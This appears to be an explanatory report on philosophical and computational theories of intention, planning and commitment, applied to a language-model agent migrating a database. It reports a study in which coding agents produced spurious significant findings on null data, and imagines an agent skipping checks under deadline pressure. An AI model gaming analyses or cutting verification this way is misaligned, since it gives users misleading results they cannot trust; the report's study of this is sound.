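# The capacities an artificial agent needs to deliberate, hold intentions over time and coordinate with others

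## What is a reflective planner?

A reflective planner is an agent that pursues goals, decides in advance how to reach them, can question those goals, and sees its current actions as part of a longer activity. Most adult humans are reflective planners. Philosophers of action, who study the difference between doing something and having it happen to you, have tried to identify the abilities this requires and how they are related. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on parts of the same problem, because a machine that acts in a changing world needs to decide what to do and then do it.

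In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2000) identified three core features of human agency. People reflect on their motivation. For example, someone who wants revenge on a colleague can ask whether that desire should influence what they do. People also form plans and policies that organise what they do later. Finally, they see themselves as agents who persist over time, and who begin, continue and finish projects. Bratman was describing "adult humans in a broadly modern world", so an artificial agent may not need all three features, or may not need them in their human form.

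A purposive agent acts in pursuit of goals, whether or not it plans or reflects. A thermostat is perhaps the simplest candidate, though philosophers would dispute that it is an agent. A planning agent also settles in advance on what to do and lets those decisions shape its later reasoning. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. Given this plan, he looks for an airline ticket and rules out a ticket to Paris, but he can decide later how to get from the airport to her house. A reflective planner could do all this and also ask whether the trip is worth making, or whether guilt is its only motive. It would treat the booking, the flight and the visit as stages of one activity of its own.

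That last ability is easy to overlook. In *Agency and time*, Ferrero (2022) contrasts following a trail of breadcrumbs with building a house. Each step on the trail merely leads to the next, whereas a builder lays a wall with the rest of the house in mind. An agent can only act now and rely on its later self to continue. It could therefore have a complete written plan and still follow each step without considering the whole, which is a concern about AI systems that resume their work from notes.

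Bratman's theory connects planning and reflection. He holds that people govern their desires through standing policies about how much weight to give a consideration, and that these policies are a kind of plan (*Structures of Agency*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

### Belief, desire, intention

The field uses some ordinary words in slightly more precise senses. A belief is what the agent takes to be true and relies on when it acts. A desire inclines it towards some outcome. An intention is a commitment to act, now or later, that the agent does not readily reconsider and that guides its further reasoning. A plan is a set of intentions, usually incomplete, linked as means to ends.

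Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, brings out the difference between desiring and intending with a small case. He may want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, and there is nothing irrational in that. If he intends both while knowing the same thing, he has made a mistake. (His full case for treating intention as a separate state rests on more than this example.)

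A planning agent deliberates, weighing options or the goals behind them to decide what to do, and uses means-end reasoning to work out how to do it. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) observed that AI researchers had concentrated on automating means-end reasoning, while decision theorists had taken the options as given and asked how to choose among them. An agent has to alternate between the two kinds of reasoning. In the paper's example, a woman who has decided to read a certain book today no longer needs to ask how best to spend the day, only how to get the book. Through means-end reasoning she identifies the library and the bookstore as options, and then she deliberates to choose one.

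Deliberation takes time, and the world can change before the agent finishes, so its conclusion may no longer fit the circumstances. Bratman and colleagues therefore gave plans a large part in their design, because an agent with a settled plan has fewer options left to think about. Their design belongs to the belief-desire-intention (BDI) family, which represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately.

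### Two weeks to move a database

Suppose a firm wants to move its customer records and invoices from an old database to a new one. It gives an AI agent two weeks to do this. Meanwhile, a second agent is rewriting the software that reads the records so that it works with the new database.

A merely purposive system could do some of this. A script that copies each uncopied record until none remain has a goal in a thin sense, and it might be all the firm needed if nobody were using the database. But people are using it, and there is more than one way to move it. The agent could shut the old database for a weekend and copy everything at once, which would be quick, but a fault in the copy might leave the staff with nothing to work from on Monday. Or it could run the two databases side by side and move one table at a time (a table holds one kind of record, such as invoices), which is slower but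 much easier to undo. The deadline alone doesn't determine which option is better, so the agent has to deliberate about how to weigh speed against safety.

Suppose the agent decides to go table by table, starting with customers and ending with invoices. The plan is incomplete, because the agent can leave the conversion of old invoice dates until it reaches the invoices. But the plan already changes what the agent has to think about. It must now work out how to keep two copies of the customer table in sync while staff continue editing them, and it no longer has to consider a weekend shutdown.

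On day five the agent comes across a tool for copying in bulk that looks faster. Reopening the whole plan every time something like this turned up would use up the two weeks, but if the agent never reopened it, it would carry on even as the old server began to fail. Reopening a settled question is called reconsideration, and revision is the change of plan that may follow. A revision can also change part of a plan while leaving the overall plan in place. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, gives the example of switching from criminal law to tort law while continuing towards a law degree. Similarly, the migrating agent could swap the order of two tables and still carry out the same migration.

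The agent also makes mistakes of its own. On day seven it marks the new customer table as finished because the table has exactly as many records as the old one. But its conversion script has cut every surname off at twenty letters, which a record count can't reveal. To catch and fix this, the agent has to monitor its work with checks that target the likely faults, then act on what it finds. These are the two halves of self-regulation, monitoring and control, and an agent can manage one without the other. An agent that logs the damaged surnames and moves on to the invoices without fixing them has monitored its work but not controlled it.

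The second agent is writing software that expects each customer's name in a single field. If the migrating agent decides on day eight to split the name into two fields, the software will fail even if both agents are doing their own jobs well. Each agent at least has to anticipate what the other will do, but Bratman thinks acting together requires more. He borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers walking alongside each other on a crowded sidewalk adjust their steps to avoid colliding but still aren't walking together. Two agents with a shared intention would each aim to make the records and software work together, and would fit their plans to each other for that reason. Bratman allows that some creatures might plan well individually and be good at anticipating others without having the capacity for shared intention.

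By day eleven the migrating agent is behind, and it has begun to skip checks to meet the deadline. A planning agent might rearrange the remaining work. A reflective planner could also ask whether the deadline should have carried so much weight in its choices, given why the firm wanted the records moved. Asking this doesn't overrule the firm, which set the deadline, and the sensible result may simply be to send the firm a message.

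### What the agent consists of

In late 2026, the agent in this story would most likely be a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and instructions so that it can act over many steps. The programmer Simon Willison defines such an agent more briefly as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot access a database by itself. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes how such a model can act. The model produces text in a prescribed format that specifies an action, such as running a command. An ordinary computer program, called the harness, executes the command and adds the result to the context, the text the model works from. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until it produces a final answer. The harness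 also supplies the standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, and it carries out only the actions that the user's permissions allow. The word "agent" is now mostly used for systems in which the model itself chooses the actions and their order. If a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls beforehand, the system is called a workflow.

The model retains nothing from one run to the next. This matters for a two-week job because the work will outgrow the context window (the limited amount of text the model can take in at once), and the agent will have to work in separate sessions. In a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, the AI company Anthropic wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

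Continuity therefore has to come from outside the model. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on agent memory, describes several ways to bring stored text back in. The harness loads some files in full before the loop starts. The agent opens others as it works, and some systems search a store for fragments that resemble the current task. Another common method is for the model to summarize its context and continue from the summary, which may lose something a later step needs. In the migration, the summary could omit the one line recording that the second agent is relying on a single name field. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that reduces this risk by keeping a full event log outside the context window, which the agent can consult later.

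Such a system can have a plan in a fairly literal sense. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss agents whose beliefs, desires and plans are recorded in files in plain English. The surrounding program gives each record its role by specifying how the model uses it to choose what to do. Their main case is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing record of its observations. The model used these to plan the resident's next day, and the plan could change in response to new events. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That resident invited all the others, asked what activities they would like, and included their answers in the plan.

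What a language-model agent can do therefore depends on both the model and its harness, and what the harness needs to do changes with the model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so its engineers added resets to the harness. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the tendency was gone and the resets were unnecessary.

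### Agency, reflective planning and skill

We can ask whether the migrating system is an agent, whether it is a reflective planner, and whether it is good at moving databases. Arguments about AI agents often shift between these questions, even though the answers can differ.

Whether something counts as an agent depends heavily on the theory one adopts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents a standard conception, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and a standard theory, which explains such action by the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause it. Daniel Dennett would attribute these states to a system whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, a test that an AI system could pass fairly easily. Realists about the mind also require the right internal states, and it is far from obvious that AI systems have them. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*,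 objects that a theory modelled on human intentional action has trouble giving a positive account of anything simpler. Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) started with something simpler and count even bacteria as agents, because a bacterium regulates its own dealings with its surroundings and keeps itself alive. Artificial systems fail their test because they have no metabolism to maintain. On this definition, the migrating system could do everything a planner does and still not be an agent, even though a bacterium that plans nothing could be one.

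Asking whether something is a reflective planner means asking what kind of agent it is or resembles. Harry Frankfurt made a similar distinction in 1971, when he argued that persons, unlike other agents, care about which of their desires move them to act. A general theory of agency doesn't have to explain that difference, and we can study the difference without first deciding what counts as an agent.

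Competence at a task is poor evidence of self-regulation, which needs its own tests. A fixed workflow written by a good engineer could move every record perfectly without making any decisions of its own, and a thoughtful person could do the same job badly. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. The agents were able to run the statistics, but they reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single test chosen in advance. The request invited such results. But in another test, on immigration and support for welfare, one agent explicitly tried to restrain its own search for results and still chose the same analysis 2.42 times as often on versions of the data where that analysis was significant.

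From here on, this report defines each capacity by its function. An agent has an intention, in this sense, if some state of the whole system keeps a question settled, prompts the agent to work out the means and rules out conflicting options. This leaves open whether the system is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that most theories of belief and desire don't tie these states to conscious experience. On one widely held account, for instance, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees about belief, because he counts dispositions to conscious experience as part of believing. If he is right and the migrating agent has no experiences, it is at most a borderline believer, even if it finds and repairs every damaged surname.

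## What does an intention add to beliefs and desires?

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson explained intentional action without treating intention as a separate mental state. In his account, when someone flips a switch on purpose, a desire for light and a belief that flipping the switch will produce it cause the movement. Intentions about the future fit this account less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the case of a person who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book, so there is no action for a desire and a belief to explain. Davidson later accepted that such a person is in a state of intending, which he took to be an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable.

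Bratman (1987) thought this still missed most of what intentions do. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, which set out his planning theory, he began with intentions for the future and asked what use they are to the people who have them.

### Reasons to settle things early

People often decide what to do in advance, instead of waiting until they have to act and then doing whatever looks best. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons for this. One is that people are not "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time, and they often have little of it left when they have to act. Deciding early lets their earlier thinking shape what they do later. Suppose an agent moving a firm's database finds, ten minutes before the staff start work, that the night's copy has failed. It has no time to test the different ways of recovering, but if it has already settled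 on restoring the old table, it can do that.

The other reason is coordination. Once someone has settled what to do on Friday, they and other people can plan Wednesday and Thursday around it. The second agent, which is rewriting the firm's software, needs to know which table will move next, and it can't learn this from a partner that decides afresh every night.

These benefits depend on the decision lasting until the time for action and then controlling what the agent does. Bratman argues that even an agent's strongest desire can't be relied on for this. In his example, he most wants to go to the Tanner library at noon but is still seriously considering a concert. He hasn't settled the question, so he has no reason yet to look up the buses, and when noon comes he may just start deliberating again. If he had intended to go, he would have stopped comparing the library with the concert and started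 thinking about how to get there.

### The three jobs of an intention

Bratman's plan to fly home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening shows what an intention adds. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he chooses between them by comparing speed and convenience with cost. He still uses his beliefs and desires to weigh the options, but his intentions determine which options he weighs. He doesn't reconsider whether to fly on Sunday, which would also mean rethinking his wife's plan to meet him when he lands.

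So an agent with an intention has to work out how to carry it out, rules out options that conflict with it, and tends not to reconsider it. Bratman says that intentions provide "framework reasons". The intention to fly on Sunday affects which other choices the agent considers at all, rather than being one more reason to fly that is weighed alongside the ticket price. The agent can also take the intended action for granted in its other plans, as Bratman and colleagues pointed out. If an agent migrating a database intends to move the customer table on Wednesday, it can plan Thursday's work assuming the table has moved.

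A plan can do all this while leaving much open. Since agents can't foresee how the world will change, detailed plans for the distant future are often wasted effort. Bratman and colleagues describe plans that are partial in time, such as a day's plan that includes a lecture, a meeting and a school pick-up but leaves open what to do between the last two. Plans can also be partial in structure, as when someone has decided to buy a book but not which route to take to the shop or which card to pay with. Some details never enter the plan. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, imagines a shopper who intends to buy cheese for a pasta dish but never plans to buy a particular number of grams.

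### Consistency, coherence and stability

Intentions serve these functions well only if they fit together and last. Bratman expresses this as three norms, which he regards as requirements of rationality.

The norm of consistency requires an agent's intentions to be consistent with each other and with its beliefs. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman calls a set of intentions weakly consistent if they could all belong to one plan that it is possible to carry out. They are strongly consistent, as the norm requires, if the agent could carry out that plan if all its beliefs were true. Suppose the migrating agent intends to delete the old customer table on Wednesday to free up space, and also intends to let the staff go on editing that table until Friday. Either intention would be reasonable alone, but the agent can't carry out both. If it intends to copy the invoices on Saturday night while believing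 that the server will be off all weekend, the conflict is between an intention and a belief.

Because plans are partial, a conflict may appear only when the agent fills in the details. Bratman and colleagues point out that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is compatible with a plan to buy a book, but not with a plan to buy it with cash. An agent therefore has to check for consistency again as it adds to its plans.

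An agent violates the norm of means-end coherence if it intends an end, believes that it must intend a certain means to achieve that end, and doesn't intend the means. An agent can leave a step unplanned until it believes it needs to plan it. The migrating agent could put off converting the old invoice dates, but suppose that on day nine it intends to copy the invoices that night and believes it must convert the dates first. If it still doesn't intend to convert them, it has violated the norm, and the invoices will arrive with dates that the new software can't read. It could fix this by planning the conversion or by dropping its intention to copy the invoices that night.

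Stability is harder to state exactly. Roughly, an agent should by default not reopen a settled question unless its relevant beliefs or desires change, and to some extent even when they do. Davidson had compared an intention to "an interim report", based on what the agent knows now. Bratman thinks the comparison is misleading, because people build other plans on an intention once they have it. Suppose the second agent has rewritten the customer screens first because the customer table was due to move first. If the migrating agent changes the order on day three to save an hour, the finished screens will have no data to run on.

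If the agent comes to believe that it can't do what it intends, it has to reconsider. Bratman concludes that otherwise it can be reasonable for the agent to act on an intention, even one it would reasonably have dropped after reconsidering, because reconsidering takes time and effort.

### When two options tie

The case for a separate state of intention is perhaps easiest to see when an agent has no preference. *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* (Ulatowski, 2021) explains how Bratman used a choice between two bookstores to challenge Davidson's view that an intention is a judgement about what is desirable. The same problem arises if the migrating agent has finished with customers and could move either the addresses or the phone numbers next, with neither choice better. If intending something means judging it at least as good as the alternatives, the agent intends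 to move the addresses next and also intends to move the phone numbers next, although it knows that only one of them can be next. If intending something means judging it better than the alternatives, the agent intends neither. The agent needs to intend exactly one, and its ranking of the options can't provide that intention.

Exact ties may be rare, but philosophers also discuss options that are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are too different to count as equal. A small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice. The speed of a weekend shutdown and the safety of moving one table at a time might be on a par. Eugene Chislenko has suggested that an agent facing a tie can drift until one option stands out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that drifting might save Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay, since it could wander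 closer to one of them, but that it wouldn't help with options on a par.

A random choice breaks a tie only once. If the program ranks the tables again an hour later, it will find the same tie and may pick the other one, leaving two tables half copied. To prevent this, it has to store the first choice and treat the question as closed, and the stored choice then functions as an intention. *Intentions in tension* (Tolvanen, 2019) recounts a similar point by Bratman about two equally good highways to San Francisco. A driver who has settled on Route 101 would be irrational to turn off for Route 280, even though the reasons for each route are still evenly balanced.

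Ulatowski objects that settling on one of two equally good bookstores doesn't show that it was the right one to choose, so planning avoids the tie without solving it. That is true, but Bratman's argument requires only that an agent can settle a question that its ranking of the options leaves open. Ulatowski also argues that a plan is useless if the agent can abandon it at the last minute. This seems too strong, since a plan the agent usually keeps still saves most of the deliberation.

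### Could intentions be made of beliefs and desires?

An intention could do everything described so far and still consist of beliefs and desires arranged in the right way. David Velleman, for example, has treated an intention as a kind of belief, an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment because the agent wants it fulfilled. In his early version, people want to understand themselves, so they tend to do what they expect to do. Bratman objected that this tendency should also make people act on expectations that are plainly not intentions, such as the belief that one is about to trip over a step. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler hold that to intend something is simply to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. This excludes Bratman's case, because nobody concludes from practical reasoning that they will trip.

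Michael Ridge explains intention in terms of desire. To explain why people stop deliberating once they have decided, he adds a further desire not to go on deliberating unless relevant information comes up. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, also reduces intention to desire and belief, but thinks Ridge's account misdescribes the experience of having an intention. People with such a desire would keep watching their own thoughts for signs of deliberation. Also, someone with a free afternoon may not mind thinking further about a trip they already intend to take.

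On Sinhababu's account, an intention is a desire accompanied by a belief that acting in a certain way, in a certain situation, would make the desired outcome more likely. The two must be ready to produce the action, without further reasoning, once the agent believes the situation has come. He then tries to explain how such a state could do each of the three jobs Bratman gives intentions. He argues that people look for means because desires direct attention to ways of satisfying them, and that they rule out conflicting options because people who believe they will be at the library at noon don't plan to be elsewhere. He thinks their resistance to reconsidering an intention needs little explanation, because mental states in general persist until something disturbs them.

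The account of resistance looks like the weak point of Sinhababu's reduction. He makes an intention about as stable as the desires behind it, so it is least stable when those desires are nearly equal. He expects someone torn between vodka and tequila to change their mind several times on the way to the bar. People may well behave this way, but a planner may need stability most in such cases. The migrating agent, for example, has to stick to addresses even when it has no preference for them, because its partner is relying on the choice.

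Cariani argues that even if human intentions turn out to be combinations of beliefs and desires, a designer still has reason to give intentions a special role, because they function differently in the machine from mere desires. The objection that intentions reduce to beliefs and desires therefore matters little for building agents. Even Sinhababu allows that engineers could build AIs whose intentions aren't made of beliefs and desires, since his claim is about how human minds happen to work. According to Tolvanen, Bratman's 1987 case also relied less on showing that a reduction is impossible than on what we learn by treating intentions as distinct.

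Cariani's reply shows that an agent needs something to play the role of an intention, but not that it needs a separate component to do so. The BDI designs store intentions separately, but in a language-model agent, the plan to move addresses next might just be a sentence in a text file, worded like a prediction, and still play that role.

### Do the norms have any force of their own?

The other objection is about the norms. Bratman described a player with two video games, one for each hand, who tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he can't hit both, and he knows it. Trying for both is sensible because it improves his chances of hitting one. To keep the consistency norm, Bratman said that the player only tries to hit each target and doesn't intend to hit either. Hugh McCann thought it simpler to say that the player intends to hit both and that the norm can be outweighed.

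Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny went further and called such norms a myth. In their view, an agent has reasons to do particular things, and consistency and coherence add nothing to those reasons. If the migrating agent forgets to convert the invoice dates, the problem is that the firm can't read its invoices. If there was no good reason to copy the invoices, it is hard to see what is wrong with failing to convert the dates. Kolodny has suggested that caring about coherence as such would be caring about mere "psychic tidiness". Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, takes the challenge seriously. People often want an end without wanting the means, and want things they can't have together, so he has to explain why plans should be different.

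In 1987 his answer was pragmatic. Agents who follow the norms do better over the long run at getting what they rationally want. This is a good reason to be a planner in general, but it does less to explain why an agent should follow a norm when breaking it would do no harm. If the general benefit gives the agent a reason to comply in every case, the agent could gain a reason to carry out a bad decision just by having made it. The migrating agent, having foolishly chosen a weekend shutdown, would have a new reason to go through with it. If the general benefit doesn't carry over to the particular case, the agent seems to have good reason to maintain a habit of reasoning badly.

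Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, accepts that the pragmatic answer is incomplete and supplements it with an appeal to self-governance. Roughly, agents govern themselves when their own standpoint guides what they do, and a planning agent's standpoint consists partly of its plans. If an agent intends to copy the invoices tonight but doesn't intend the conversion it believes it must plan first, it has no coherent position on tonight's work that could guide it. The norm forbids only this combination, so the agent can also satisfy it by giving up its intention to copy the invoices, and a foolish decision therefore doesn't create a reason to carry it out.

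This explains why incoherence is a defect in the agent, even when the end was worthless. It is less clear whether it gives the agent a reason to avoid the defect every time. Bratman grants that the value of self-governance isn't enough to create rational pressure to pursue it, since there are more good things than anyone has time for. He argues that agents who can already plan and govern themselves over time are under rational pressure to make such self-governance one of their ends. Philosophers still disagree about that step.

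Kieran Setiya raised a further difficulty about ends that an agent can't give up. If the agent can't drop the end, it can satisfy the norm only by intending the means, and the foolish decision seems to justify itself after all. Bratman's answer was that an agent stuck with an end isn't governing itself in that matter, so the reason from self-governance doesn't apply. That may be right, but his defence would then barely apply to an artificial agent whose designers had permanently fixed its goal.

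The pragmatic answer is enough for the designers, because they are choosing general habits for a machine and can judge those habits by their results over many tasks. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman limited how far the long-run benefits of a habit can justify a particular act by a reflective human planner. He wanted to avoid "rule-worship", the mistake of following a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. But he conjectured that someone designing a planner with limited resources might not need this limit.

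## How are intentions specified in a machine?

To build a planner based on Bratman's theory, an engineer has to decide where the program stores an intention, which procedures consult it, and when the program may delete it. Computer scientists began working on these questions in the late 1980s. Some designed programs, while others wrote logics that specify how an intention should behave regardless of the program that produces it.

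### A design built around a filter

In 1988, Bratman and colleagues published a design that later became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-Bounded Machine Architecture). It has separate stores for beliefs, desires and the plans the agent has adopted. A fourth store, the plan library, holds recipes for things the agent knows how to do, such as copying a table. A recipe becomes one of the agent's plans only if the agent adopts it.

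Suppose an agent with this design is on the third day of a database migration. It has decided to move the customer table first, but has not decided how to keep the old and new copies in step while staff edit them. A component called the means-end reasoner finds three ways to do this. The agent could lock the table while copying it, have the old database forward every edit to the new one, or compare the two copies each night and repair any differences. Meanwhile, the opportunity analyzer, which looks for options created by changes in the world, detects that the office will be closed on Friday and proposes shutting everything down that day and copying all the data.

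All four options go to the compatibility filter. Locking the table conflicts with the plan to let the staff keep editing, and the shutdown conflicts with the plan to go table by table, so the filter removes both without assessing their merits. The deliberation process then weighs the two remaining options and picks forwarding. This choice becomes a new intention inside the larger plan. The intention doesn't specify how to install the forwarding, so the means-end reasoner works that out next.

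The filter saves time only if it is much cheaper to run than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest limiting it to conflicts that a fast algorithm can find, such as two actions that overlap in time. They would also tolerate some errors. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't. A filter that checked only for overlaps would be leaky, since it would let the agent schedule a backup on Thursday that fills the disk it needs on Friday. (The design also has a filter override, which can send an incompatible option to deliberation anyway and so reopen a plan.)

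IRMA shows how plans can reduce the amount of thinking an agent has to do, but it is a block diagram that leaves several components unspecified. Bratman and colleagues list procedures that still need to be developed, including one that detects when a plan is about to become incoherent and one that monitors old plans as beliefs change. They concentrate on how plans prompt means-end reasoning and rule out options, and say much less about how an agent's plans should affect its beliefs about the future. The design also does not define commitment. The contents of the intention store count as intentions because of how the other components use them.

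### Intention as a goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque (1990) set out to define commitment in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*. They defined intention in terms of simpler notions, which puts them on the reductive side of the dispute about whether intentions consist of beliefs and desires, though their definition also uses time.

Their logic uses possible worlds, each of which is a complete course of events. An agent believes something if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. From these worlds the agent selects the ones it prefers, and it has chosen whatever is true in all of them. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write the definition of a persistent goal like this, for an agent *x* and a condition *p*:

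$$\text{P-GOAL}(x,p) \equiv \text{CHOOSE}(x, \text{LATER}\ p) \wedge \text{BEL}(x, \neg p) \wedge \text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p) \vee \text{BEL}(x, \Box\neg p),\ \neg\text{CHOOSE}(x, \text{LATER}\ p)\big)$$

In words, the agent has chosen that *p* will come true later, and it believes that *p* isn't true yet. It won't stop choosing *p* until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will (the box means "always"). Suppose the migrating agent has a persistent goal that the invoices be in the new database. It can drop this goal once it believes that they are there or that they can never get there, but not just because another job looks more interesting.

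An agent's intention to act is a persistent goal to have done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents. If the migrating agent intends to delete the old customer table, but a faulty clean-up script deletes it first, the agent hasn't carried out its intention. If the agent intends to bring about a result, such as freeing disk space, it must believe that some course of action would achieve that result, and the course that does achieve it must be one that the agent hadn't ruled out.

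Cohen and Levesque call this demanding sort of commitment fanatical. They also define a relativized version, which the agent may drop when it stops believing that some background condition holds. The migrating agent's goal of moving the invoices could be relative to its belief that the firm wants them moved. The condition can also concern another agent's intentions. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) later defined goals that a team commits to jointly.

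Creel and colleagues describe some odd consequences that Munindar Singh found in the theory in 1992. An agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the thing isn't yet done. If a migrating agent ran its copy command twice in a row, it couldn't have intended the second run. An agent also can't hold two intentions at once unless it knows in advance how it will interleave their steps. The most serious problem is that, given the theory's other assumptions, a persistent goal can be guaranteed to come true even if the agent does nothing to achieve it.

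Creel and colleagues repair the definitions by tying each action to an expected outcome. For example, a lumberjack can intend each stroke of the axe because each is expected to deepen the cut. They also distinguish a weak intention for the future, which doesn't require a full plan, from a strong intention for the present, which does. To handle self-fulfilling goals, they assume that agents don't put things off forever.

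Whether an agent currently has a persistent goal depends partly on what it will do later, so an engineer cannot confirm that a program satisfies the definition just by inspecting its current memory. The engineer would have to prove something about all the ways the program might run. Changing the details of the definition would not remove this difficulty.

### The dentist problem

Someone who intends to have a tooth filled may believe that it will hurt without intending the pain. If the filling turns out to be painless, they won't look for another way to feel pain. Similarly, the agent in the migration knows that forwarding every edit will slow down the staff's screens, but it doesn't intend the slowness. If it did, it would work out how to bring it about and would reject a network upgrade as incompatible with its plans.

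Logics of possible worlds do not easily separate what an agent intends from the side effects it expects. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent selects its preferred worlds from the ones it considers possible. If a dental patient chooses to get a filling and is certain it will hurt, all the worlds they prefer contain both the filling and the pain, so by the logic's definition they have chosen the pain too.

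Cohen and Levesque accept that the patient has chosen the pain in this thin sense, but they deny that it is a persistent goal. An agent can drop a persistent goal only if it believes that the goal has been achieved or never will be. Suppose the patient hears of an anaesthetic that might block the pain. Some of the patient's preferred worlds are now painless, so the patient no longer chooses pain, despite not believing that the pain has already happened or that it never will. The pain was therefore not a persistent goal.

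Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this answer depends on the patient's belief changing. A patient who stays certain that fillings hurt will keep choosing the pain until they feel it, so the pain is a persistent goal after all. How firmly someone believes in a side effect shouldn't determine whether they intend it.

Their own logic treats intention as a basic state, like belief, and gives each world a branching future. The branches represent the agent's choices, while the differences between worlds represent what the agent doesn't know. For the migrating agent, the old server might be sound in one world and failing in another. Each world would have one branch for moving the addresses next and another for moving the phone numbers next. Every world the agent considers possible must have a corresponding goal world, which is the same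 tree with some branches removed. Every goal world must in turn have an intention world, which keeps only the branches the agent has committed to.

These requirements avoid the dentist problem because they apply in only one direction. The agent may have additional goal worlds that match no world it considers possible, including one in which the filling is painless. The pain then isn't in all the goal worlds, so it isn't a goal, however certain of the pain the patient is. The patient can still use that belief when planning, for instance by taking along a strong painkiller.

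This gives the right result, although it is a little strange to represent someone's goals partly by worlds they believe can't happen. It also handles only side effects that an agent merely believes will follow. Intentions in this logic are closed under implication, so an agent who intends one thing, and intends that it imply another, also intends the other. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their agents also intend every logical truth, so the migrating agent would intend that Friday either is or isn't a holiday.

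### Three rules for dropping an intention

Because Rao and Georgeff don't build persistence into the definition of intention, they can add it as a separate rule and compare different rules. Each has the same form:

$$\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p) \rightarrow \text{inevitable}\big(\text{INTEND}(\text{inevitable}\,\Diamond p)\ \text{until}\ R\big)$$

The diamond means "eventually", and "inevitable" means "on every branch". So if the agent intends that *p* will come about, it keeps that intention, whatever happens, until the release condition *R* holds. ("Optional", in the table, means "on at least one branch".)

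| Type of agent | Release condition *R* | When the agent may drop the intention |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(*p*) | It believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(*p*) or not BEL(optional ◇*p*) | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is an option |
| Open-minded | BEL(*p*) or not GOAL(optional ◇*p*) | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

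Suppose the migrating agent intends to copy the old invoices, and the firm then finds that its accountants already hold a complete set. Copying is still possible, so a single-minded agent carries on. An open-minded agent can stop once copying is no longer one of its goals. If the only disk holding the invoices is destroyed, both agents can stop, because in this logic an agent can't have a goal it doesn't believe is an option.

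A blind agent has to keep its intention to copy the invoices even after the disk is destroyed. An agent in this logic can intend only what it believes to be an option, so it must go on believing that it can copy them. In a later paper, Rao and Georgeff describe such an agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. They also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blind agent can drop its intention only if it believes it has succeeded, so in this logic it will eventually believe it has copied invoices that no longer exist.

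Rao and Georgeff prove this result as a theorem, along with similar ones for the other types. If all the agent's beliefs are also true, the agent actually succeeds. They admit that these theorems are less useful than one would like, because they hold whether or not the agent ever acts on its intentions. Singh found much the same fault in Cohen and Levesque. In a further theorem that does involve action, a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it does only what it intends and if, after each step, it still believes what it had expected to believe, which it would not after an unexpected crash.

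Agents can also mix the rules. Rao and Georgeff describe one that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. A migrating agent of this type would accept that the firm no longer wants the invoices. But as long as the firm did want them, the agent would stick to its decision to go table by table unless it stopped believing that this could work.

Rao and Georgeff give rules only for how long an agent keeps an intention. They leave aside how it forms intentions by deliberating and how it modifies them when circumstances change. They also leave the choice of rule to the designer. Researchers have since tested how different degrees of commitment perform.

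### What the programs kept

Engineers can use a logic of this kind as a specification to check a program against, or the program itself can reason with it. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why the second use fails. If a program had to prove theorems about its beliefs and intentions before each action, there would be no limit on how long it might take to act, and its situation could change in the meantime.

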